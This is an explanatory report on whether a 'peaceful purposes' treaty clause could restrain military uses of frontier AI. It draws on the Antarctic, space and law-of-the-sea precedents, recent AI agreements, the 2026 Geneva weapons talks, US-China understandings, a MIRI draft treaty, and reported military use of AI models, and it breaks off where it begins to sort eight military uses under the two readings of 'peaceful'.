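# Whether a peaceful-purposes clause could constrain military uses of frontier AI

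## What "peaceful purposes" means and why frontier AI is a hard case

A peaceful-purposes clause is a treaty provision that reserves a place, a thing or an activity for peaceful use. States have agreed to such clauses for Antarctica, the Moon and the oceans, but they have never agreed on what "peaceful" means. Some governments and scholars take the word to exclude all military activity. Others take it to exclude only aggression, which leaves armed forces free to prepare for defence. An international agreement on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could include a similar clause. It is an open question whether that clause would restrain any army, intelligence service or weapons laboratory, and much of the answer depends on details that differ considerably among the older treaties.

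Suppose a defence ministry runs one such model. An intelligence analyst uses it to summarise intercepted messages, a logistics officer to plan fuel deliveries to an air base, and an engineer to help design a missile. A cyber unit uses it to find flaws in software, which the unit may then repair or exploit. All four use the same model, and some of their requests look just like civilian ones, since a haulage company also plans fuel deliveries and a bank also looks for flaws in its software. If the government had promised to use frontier AI "for peaceful purposes only", one lawyer could argue that all four uses break the promise and another that none does, and each could cite a treaty in support.

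A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. This produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. A job that runs on such chips, such as training a model or answering the analyst's request, is called a workload. Technology that serves both civilian and military ends is called dual use, and frontier AI is dual use in an unusually strong sense. Ships are also dual use, but a warship and a ferry are different objects, whereas the ministry and the bank may be running identical weights on identical chips.

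### The words of the older treaties

Three treaties supply most of the precedent. Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), and the Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967 (United Nations, 2002). The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or *UNCLOS*, has three relevant articles: Article 88 on the high seas, Article 141 in *Principles Governing the Area* (the "Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction), and Article 301 in *General Provisions*.

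| Provision | What it covers | Operative words | Acts it forbids by name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty, Article I | The area south of 60° South | "shall be used for peaceful purposes only" | "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV, second paragraph | The Moon and other celestial bodies | "exclusively for peaceful purposes" | Military bases, installations and fortifications; weapons tests; military manoeuvres |
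| UNCLOS, Article 88 | The high seas | "shall be reserved for peaceful purposes" | None |
| UNCLOS, Article 141 | The deep seabed | "open to use exclusively for peaceful purposes by all States" | None |
| UNCLOS, Article 301 | All rights and duties under the convention | "refrain from any threat or use of force" | Threat or use of force |

The Antarctic text is the strictest. The words "inter alia" and "such as" make its bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only examples, so the ban also covers military measures that nobody had thought of in 1959. The Outer Space Treaty keeps the examples but omits the general ban on military measures. Anything military on the Moon that is not a base, installation, fortification, weapons test or manoeuvre is therefore prohibited only if the word "peaceful" is enough to exclude it. A rover that relays targeting data might fall into this category.

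The Outer Space Treaty mentions "peaceful purposes" in its preamble, but the binding duty covers only celestial bodies. In orbit, Article IV forbids only the placing of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. According to Hobe (2015), in *The Meaning of Peaceful Purposes in Article IV*, this gap was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to be free to use reconnaissance satellites and intercontinental missiles, so they turned down an Indian proposal to extend "exclusively for peaceful purposes" to all of outer space.

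Articles 88 and 141 of the sea convention contain neither a list nor a definition. Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", comes closest to a definition. It repeats, nearly word for word, the UN Charter's ban on force.

### Two readings

"Peaceful" can be read as "non-military", which excludes all military activity, including defense. It can also be read as "non-aggressive", which excludes only uses that violate the UN Charter's ban on force and so allows defensive military use.

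The second reading therefore takes its content from two articles of the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" when an armed attack occurs. A state using this right must immediately report its measures to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has done what is needed to restore peace. The two articles leave many military activities unrestricted, since an army can train, buy weapons, plan campaigns and stockpile fuel without using or threatening force against anyone.

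The textual case for the non-military reading starts from Article I of the Antarctic Treaty. Directly after the phrase "peaceful purposes only", the article bans military measures "inter alia", which presents them as examples of non-peaceful use. The next paragraph permits military personnel and equipment "for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". That permission would be unnecessary if ordinary military activity already counted as peaceful. The Outer Space Treaty contains a similar permission for military personnel on celestial bodies.

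Persoz (2023) finds in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* that during the disarmament talks of the late 1950s, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Italy and Canada all used "peaceful" as a synonym for "non-military".

One reply is that the Antarctic Treaty includes a military ban, which suggests that states know how to write such a ban when they want one. Where states wrote only "peaceful purposes", perhaps they wanted less.

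Article 301 is the best textual support for the non-aggressive reading. Its heading refers to peaceful uses, and its text only restates the Charter rule on force. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2023) note in *Peaceful Purposes Reservation in the Law of the Sea Convention* that the English text has "uses" in Article 301 and "purposes" in Article 88, but the equally authoritative French and Spanish versions of Article 301 refer to using the sea for peaceful *purposes*. The drafting history also supports this reading. Ten states first proposed the sentence on force as an addition to Article 88, to clarify it, and the conference later made it a separate article.

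The rest of the sea convention fits this reading too. Moritaki Hayashi, whose 2005 analysis the Nippon Foundation reproduces, points out that the convention restricts certain military activities in the territorial sea, the belt of water next to the coast, but has no matching list for the waters beyond it. The convention also lets states exempt disputes about military activities from compulsory court proceedings, which would be strange if it had already outlawed those activities.

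Not every party to the convention equates non-peaceful use with the threat or use of force. When Cape Verde joined, it declared that foreign states may not make "any non-peaceful use" of its economic zone without its consent, and gave weapons exercises as an example. The declaration rules out the threat or use of force separately, which makes sense only if the two ideas differ. Uruguay and Thailand made similar declarations. These declarations show how three governments understood "peaceful", but they cannot change the treaty for other parties.

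Armed forces can easily accept the non-aggressive reading. In its June 2020 doctrine, quoted by the defence and foreign policy outlet War on the Rocks, the US Space Force wrote that the United States "acknowledges that the use of space is for peaceful purposes". A military service that operates in space could hardly endorse that sentence if "peaceful" meant non-military. The International Institute of Space Law notes in *Peaceful Purposes* that scholars disagree on whether the word adds anything to the general law on force if it means only non-aggressive.

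The line the Charter draws is also unclear. Hayashi explains that lawyers generally take its ban on force to cover indirect force, such as one state's participation in attacks by irregular bands, and that a 1970 UN declaration added forcible reprisals. But the Charter dates from 1945, and he leaves open whether modern electronic operations can amount to a use of force. His examples are aircraft and ships that provoke a coastal state's defences to record the response, locate and track warships precisely enough for an attack to follow, or interfere with computer systems. The analyst and the cyber unit in the imagined ministry do roughly this kind of work. Even a government that accepts the non-aggressive reading could not confidently classify all of it as permitted or prohibited.

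### How treaty law chooses between them

Courts and foreign ministries choose between readings of a treaty by applying the rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The General Assembly, in its resolution on *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, took note of conclusions stating that these rules are also customary law. They therefore apply to states that never joined the convention and to treaties older than it, such as the Outer Space Treaty.

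Interpretation starts with Article 31, the *General rule of interpretation*, which requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement between all the parties. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law, including those in the Charter. Under Article 31, a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, so a definition in the treaty overrides the ordinary meaning.

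Article 32 adds supplementary means of interpretation, mainly the negotiating record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. Interpreters may use these to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous, obscure or plainly absurd.

The early steps of treaty interpretation do little to clarify the phrase "peaceful purposes". Dictionaries define "peaceful" as "friendly", "amicable" or "inclined to peace", which Hobe finds unhelpful. Appealing to object and purpose is circular, because the sea convention aims to promote peaceful uses of the oceans and the question is which uses are peaceful. Interpreters therefore turn to neighbouring provisions (such as Article 301), later practice and the negotiating record.

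The disagreement is sharpest over state practice, which Hobe relies on for outer space. He reports that the United States, China and India openly hold the non-aggressive reading, that Russia does so implicitly, and that a large share of American and Soviet launches served military purposes. He gives most weight to the leading space powers and cites the International Court of Justice's 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, but that judgment dealt with how customary law forms. Under Article 31, the practice has to establish the agreement of *the parties*, and what a few powerful parties do shows this only if the others have gone along with it.

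Persoz raises a related objection, that interpreters should give state practice less weight than text and context. By 1964, ten delegations had called for a binding peaceful-purposes rule for all of outer space, and one of them spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added 47 states. The non-aggressive reading prevailed anyway. Persoz explains this by the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot be sure of its rivals' intentions arms itself, and so makes the rivals less secure in turn. If fear and relative power drive what states do, then practice mostly reflects which states were strong. This criticism seems fair, but it is less useful for predicting how governments will argue, because the governments with the most practice to cite are also the ones that gain from citing it.

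State practice at sea is inconsistent. Bangladesh, Brazil, India and Pakistan hold that foreign navies need consent for military exercises in their exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which the coastal state controls the resources. Article 88 applies in these zones too. Marcos and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho observe that such restrictions have multiplied since 1982. They find the case for one narrow meaning, based on Article 301's ban on force, compelling, but they decline to dismiss the broader reading for the economic zone without a closer look. Brazil's position is awkward for both sides because it objects to exercises with weapons but bases its declaration on Article 301 rather than Article 88.

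States negotiating the sea convention never agreed on what its peaceful-purposes clause prohibited. In a 1976 debate, as Hayashi recounts it, many states understood the clause to prohibit all military activity, while others thought it prohibited only activity with aggressive aims. A third group, led by the United States, thought the test was whether an activity was consistent with the UN Charter. The American delegation added that any specific limit on military activities would require a detailed arms control agreement. The conference kept the phrase without defining it.

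The non-aggressive reading is stronger for the high seas, mostly because of Article 301. For Antarctica, the non-military reading is hard to dispute because the treaty explicitly bans military activity. Both treaties use the phrase "peaceful purposes", but the phrase itself doesn't explain why the readings differ. Interpreters of an AI agreement that contained only this phrase would follow the same steps with less text to guide them.

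### Where AI differs from Antarctica and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty applies to a bounded area, everything south of 60° South. The states that run it may send observers who have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas", and governments must give notice before they bring in military personnel or equipment. In a bounded place, such rules greatly reduce the need to define "peaceful purposes", because an inspector who finds an artillery battery there does not need to establish what it is for.

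Frontier AI is not confined to one territory. A naval staff can send its requests to a data centre in another country, and the same building may also be serving hospitals and schools. A visitor would see racks of chips but could not tell which workloads were military. A peaceful-purposes clause for AI therefore has to cover something other than territory, and the older treaties offer few models for that.

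Weights, unlike a research station, can also be in many places at once. As long as a developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines, it can in principle see what customers ask for and refuse some requests. Once a defence ministry has a copy, it can run the model on isolated computers and train it further on military data without the developer seeing any of this. Recalling the original would leave those copies in place. A government could keep its promise for every copy it controls and still have no influence over a copy that someone stole or that a company had published for anyone to download.

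The remaining difference is timing. In 1967, when no one had yet landed on the Moon, the superpowers accepted "exclusively for peaceful purposes" there, with a list of bans. The binding clause does not cover orbit, where, according to Hobe, both were already committed to surveillance, military communications and navigation by the time serious negotiations began in 1963 and 1964. Navies had used the high seas for centuries, and the provision for the high seas is a single sentence that leaves "peaceful purposes" undefined. These are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways, including how easy inspection was, but they suggest that states accept firm wording where they have little military activity to give up.

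On that pattern, frontier AI belongs with orbit and the high seas, because armed forces were already using it before any peaceful-purposes clause for it existed. The timing matters legally as well as politically. Military use that every negotiator knew about would be among the circumstances of the treaty's conclusion, which Article 32 allows an interpreter to consider. If that use continued after signature and no party protested, it would begin to look like practice that establishes agreement under Article 31. States that wanted the non-military reading would have to put it in the text, as the Antarctic Treaty does, because from the day it entered into force, an undefined clause would increasingly be read as permitting military use.

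## What AI agreements and talks now say about military use

Drafters of a peaceful-purposes clause would find little to copy in current AI agreements. The general agreements of the past few years mostly leave out military use. Governments discuss military AI in separate forums, where they have held votes and issued declarations but have adopted no binding rule specific to AI.

### Four texts that set military use aside

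The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains two exclusions. Paragraph 4 excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Paragraph 2 lets each party choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. A party "shall not be required" to do so, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. In the imagined defence ministry, the logistics officer and the missile engineer would fall under paragraph 4, while the analyst who summarises intercepted messages might fall under either.

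Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and lawmakers thought public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

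The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on AI and sustainable development, without a vote in March 2024. The United States, Britain, France and Israel were among the 55 states that sponsored the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The preamble limits the resolution to AI systems "in the non-military domain".

The newest of the four texts, which China promoted, is the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 3 expressly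 confines the organisation's work to the civilian domain, although Article 2, which lists its purposes, does not mention this limit.

| Text | What it leaves out | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence entirely; national security at each party's option | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | In force since August 2024, with duties that start in stages |
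| Resolution 78/265 | AI systems outside the "non-military domain" | A recommendation, which binds nobody |
| WAICO agreement, Article 3 | Everything outside the civilian domain | Signed July 2026; needs three ratifications |

Only the AI Act is binding law in operation, and it is EU legislation that outside powers did not negotiate. Magliveras, writing after the Shanghai ceremony, reported that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the Council of Europe convention and that none had ratified it. He also treated WAICO's entry into force as still to come. Most of the precedents available to a drafter are therefore not yet binding on the governments that endorsed them.

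### How the EU's "exclusively" test works

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor is involved. The exemption depends on the particular sale or use, so the same system can be outside the Act in a barracks and covered by it in a hospital.

Under Recital 24, the Act does not apply to a targeting system sold only to armed forces, for example. But if a company sells a single image-analysis product to both armies and police forces, it must make the product comply with the Act, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The armies can still use the product for military purposes without following the Act.

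If an army buys a civilian translation system and uses it to read captured documents, the Act doesn't cover that use, whether or not the army has modified the system. The company's duties toward its civilian customers continue. If an army lends a military system to a relief agency after a flood, the Act covers the agency's use, even though it is temporary, and the agency has to make sure the system complies unless it already does.

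All four users in the imagined ministry would therefore be outside the Act when they work for defence purposes, even if they use the same model that a bank uses under full regulation. The developer would still have all its obligations under the Act, because a company cannot exempt a general-purpose product by selling it to a military customer.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI "systems" and for the general-purpose "models" inside them. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, whereas the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions both. A laboratory that trained a frontier model solely for an army could presumably rely on the purpose of the military exclusion, but the wording would support its case less clearly.

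The word "exclusively" appears in both the AI Act and the Outer Space Treaty's rule for the Moon, but its effect is harsher in the treaty. Under the AI Act, a mixed-purpose product has to meet regulatory requirements. If a treaty reserved frontier models "exclusively for peaceful purposes", a mixed-purpose model might be unlawful altogether, and nearly every frontier model is mixed-purpose.

### An exclusion works in the opposite direction

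A scope exclusion leaves military, defence or national security matters outside an agreement. The agreement then neither permits nor forbids them, and any other law still applies. A peaceful-purposes clause brings at least some of those matters inside the agreement in order to prohibit them. For example, the Council of Europe convention does not apply when an army uses a model to help design a missile, but a peaceful-purposes clause would make that work a breach if "peaceful" were read to mean "non-military".

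Governments' incentives also reverse. A ministry that wants to avoid a rule will describe as much of its work as possible as defence under a defence exclusion, but has reason to describe it as peaceful under a peaceful-purposes clause. For example, a government could describe an officer's work planning fuel deliveries to an air base as "national defence" under the Council of Europe convention and as "peaceful" under a new AI treaty. The two descriptions are consistent if "peaceful" means non-aggressive, but the government would have to choose one if it means non-military.

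As Magliveras describes it, WAICO's civilian limit restricts what the organisation may do. It contains no promise by members about their own armed forces, so it is not a peaceful-purposes clause. One of the organisation's functions is to encourage an open-source ecosystem, and a member state's army could presumably download an openly published model like anyone else.

Lawyers tend to reuse language that governments have already accepted, so negotiators might copy the Council of Europe convention's exclusion of national defence into a frontier AI agreement. If they did, a promise to use frontier AI only for peaceful purposes would restrict almost nothing, because the activities it was meant to restrain would be outside the agreement. The drafter would have to leave the exclusion out or state that it does not apply to the peaceful-purposes clause.

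Negotiators have excluded armed forces from AI texts several times since 2024. If they concluded an agreement with a peaceful-purposes clause and no such exclusion, someone who wanted a strict reading could argue that they meant the clause to apply to armed forces. Even if that argument succeeded, interpreters would still have to decide which military uses count as peaceful.

### Votes, declarations and the Geneva talks

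Recital 24 leaves military AI to international law, but the general law on the use of force and the laws of war were not written with AI in mind. Governments have been discussing in several forums whether to add to them.

General Assembly resolution 79/239, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia has long preferred to keep such discussions within the Geneva convention on conventional weapons, where every party has a veto. The Assembly returned to the topic in 2025 with resolution 80/58. Both resolutions are recommendations, so a government can vote for them without changing what its military does.

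A separate series of summits deals with "responsible" military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a non-binding declaration on matters including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. The United States and China declined to sign. The United States had endorsed the text agreed at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries carried on.

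The most detailed evidence comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, for over a decade. In October 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the parties begin negotiations and produce a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed a slower alternative, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

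On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia had made clear they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to negotiations and a protocol.

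The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording almost hour by hour. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but the sequence of drafts is useful to anyone who has to write a clause:

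- Early in the week, a clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the operative words were in square brackets, the mark of disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday, supporters of a treaty retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
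- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate runs for two years. It commits the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves open whether that instrument will be legally binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026.

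Supporters of a treaty, including Pope Leo XIV, argued that governments must act before such weapons become too common to regulate. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop them. Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given it no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Other delegates suspected this was a tactic, and it may have been. Russia's motive made little difference, because the body works by consensus and any of its 128 parties could block a text for any reason.

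These talks concerned only autonomous weapons. Even a strong protocol would not have restricted how analysts or logistics officers use AI, and probably not how missile engineers use it either. A peaceful-purposes clause would require far more of the same governments if "peaceful" were read as "non-military".

### What Trump and Xi are reported to have agreed

On military AI, the United States and China have gone furthest in agreeing who makes decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two governments had agreed on this, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and it followed months in which China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks altogether.

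After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for incidents that involve AI and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. These measures deal with accidents and misunderstandings but do not limit what either country's armed forces may do with a model.

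The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. His descriptions, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), differ in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI". Bessent later said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

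Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a software agent that reroutes a supply convoy. A rule about only the launch of a major operation would not cover that agent or most of what happens after an operation begins. It is also unclear what "involved" requires, since the word could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or one who presses a button when prompted on a screen.

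Xi's public position is broadly similar. He called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's earlier *Global AI Governance Initiative* asks all states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using AI in the military field, wording that implies they will continue to develop and use it.

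Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A promise to keep a human involved barely reduces the leading power's lead, and gives the follower no reason to stop trying to catch up. The promise also has almost no overlap with a peaceful-purposes clause. A general who personally orders an unlawful invasion planned by a model has kept the promise. A fully automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break it, even though its purpose is peaceful on the non-aggressive reading.

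### A draft that limits capability instead of purpose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, sets out a full treaty text for the United States, China and any states that join them. The draft avoids the word "peaceful" and instead aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which the researchers think could cause human extinction. No government has adopted the draft, and the researchers say the political will for it does not exist.

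The central limits are numbers. They count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
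| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Under Article IV, each party promises to respect these limits and to allow no "entity within its jurisdiction", including its armed forces, to exceed them. The international body that runs the scheme may authorise exceptions. The examples in the text are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not defence. A government cannot justify exceeding the limits by explaining what a model was for, because Article II treats unauthorised training beyond them as an attempt to create superintelligence.

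Scher and colleagues prefer quantities to qualitative language partly because quantities avoid disputes over interpretation. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty's history supports their case more than they acknowledge. It exempted explosions "for peaceful purposes", but a peaceful explosion looks much like a weapon test, so two years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a companion treaty that put the same 150-kiloton cap on individual peaceful explosions, which meant the limit no longer depended on purpose.

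Under the draft, the imagined ministry's analyst, officer, engineer and cyber unit could all keep using existing models, because none of the fifteen articles regulates military use as such. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers all fifteen, and the closest to a rule on armed force is Article XII, which permits force in some cases. But an air force that wanted to train a large model on its own flight data might need more than 10²² FLOP. It would then have to give international staff supervised access to the data and wait for a Chinese or American inspector to approve the run in writing. This would be a heavier burden than a peaceful-purposes clause on the non-aggressive reading would impose.

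Article VII of the draft lets inspectors use different methods at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies and militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but they insist that someone must still verify that those centres are not training prohibited models. They acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. They also think it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than to establish that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. If they are right, a limit on capability would be easier to verify than any limit on purpose, whatever method inspectors use.

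Article XII is hard to reconcile with the idea of peaceful use. It authorises parties, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. It cites the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but lawyers have long disputed how far that right allows a state to strike first. The draft could therefore restrict training severely and still allow parties to use a model to help plan an air raid on a data centre.

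Even these proposals begin by limiting what AI may be used for. The first step in MIRI's suggested staged path is a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Caps on training come later, after the two governments have exchanged information and tested ways to check on each other.

### Wording the major powers might accept

States seem unlikely to agree to a clause modelled on the Antarctic Treaty. In Geneva, Russia would not accept a mandate that mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" on one kind of weapon, and the United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier. A ban on "any measures of a military nature" would be broader, also covering intelligence, logistics and cyber defence. China's position is less clear. It was not among the five states that voted no in October, but it declined to sign the modest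 declaration in A Coruña.

A bare promise to use frontier AI for "peaceful purposes" would probably meet less resistance, since the United States could read the phrase as it already does at sea and in space. Read that way, the clause would probably add very little to the UN Charter. Governments might also ask for the usual defence exclusion, in which case the clause would add nothing.

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings suggest another kind of wording, which names an act and requires a human to decide on it. American presidents of both parties have now agreed to something like this with Xi. But both understandings concern rare and extreme acts, and neither came with a way to check compliance. They don't show that the same governments would accept a ban on something their forces do every day. A short list of forbidden functions looks more promising if it starts with acts that both governments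 already reject, such as letting a model launch a nuclear weapon. The attacks on critical infrastructure in MIRI's first step might also be among the first entries, although neither government has agreed to forbid them.

A drafter could proceed without the major powers. The 163 votes in October show how many governments will support negotiations over those powers' objections, and Løvold concludes that states serious about rules on AI weapons must now pursue them outside the Geneva convention. But most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a clause without them would mainly bind governments that rent or download models from those two countries.

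## Sorting military uses of AI under the two readings

To persuade governments to accept a peaceful-purposes clause, a drafter must be able to tell them which activities they would have to stop. Most of what armed forces do with AI falls into eight categories: administration, logistics, intelligence analysis, cyber defence, offensive cyber operations, target selection, autonomous weapons and weapons research. The categories that would be prohibited differ greatly between the two readings of "peaceful".

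### Official evidence and press reports

Most of the official evidence comes from the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley told a congressional subcommittee in May that two data platforms had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. One of the platforms, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence in a single display and helps officers choose targets. Stanley named no AI model, so his testimony does not show what part a frontier model played.

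Stanley filled some of that gap in June, in a sworn statement for a lawsuit about the gas turbines that power a data centre. He stated that Maven was already using Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). AFP adds that Maven first ran on Anthropic's model Claude. In March the government acknowledged that its forces were still using Claude in the war, although it had ended its contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use. Spill, a little-known site, quotes Stanley as saying that Grok supports missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", and notes that he gave no dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that he did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. The government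 wanted the court to leave xAI's turbines running, so it had a reason to stress how much the Pentagon needed the model.

It is documented that US forces used Claude during the war, but what they used it for, including finding targets, is known only from anonymous sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post, whose story The News carried, that the system included Claude and helped to rank targets. Reuters had one source and could not determine how the forces had used Anthropic's tools, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026). *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that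 even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in a strike on an Iranian school.

The evidence on China mostly shows what its military has sought to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They warn that a request does not show that anyone delivered a working system. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* provides somewhat more direct evidence of actual use, drawing on 2,857 notices of contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years.

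Newer procurement requests name particular models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. They write that the PLA "is deploying" such models but concede that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The more cautious statement seems closer to what the documents can prove. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek.

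Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes customers that the company banned. Anthropic identified these customers itself, but its investigators could see what the customers asked Claude to do, which is more detail than congressional testimony or a tender offers.

### How each reading treats the eight uses

The non-aggressive reading applies the UN Charter's ban on force to the operation the AI serves, and that ban does not cover force the Security Council has authorised.

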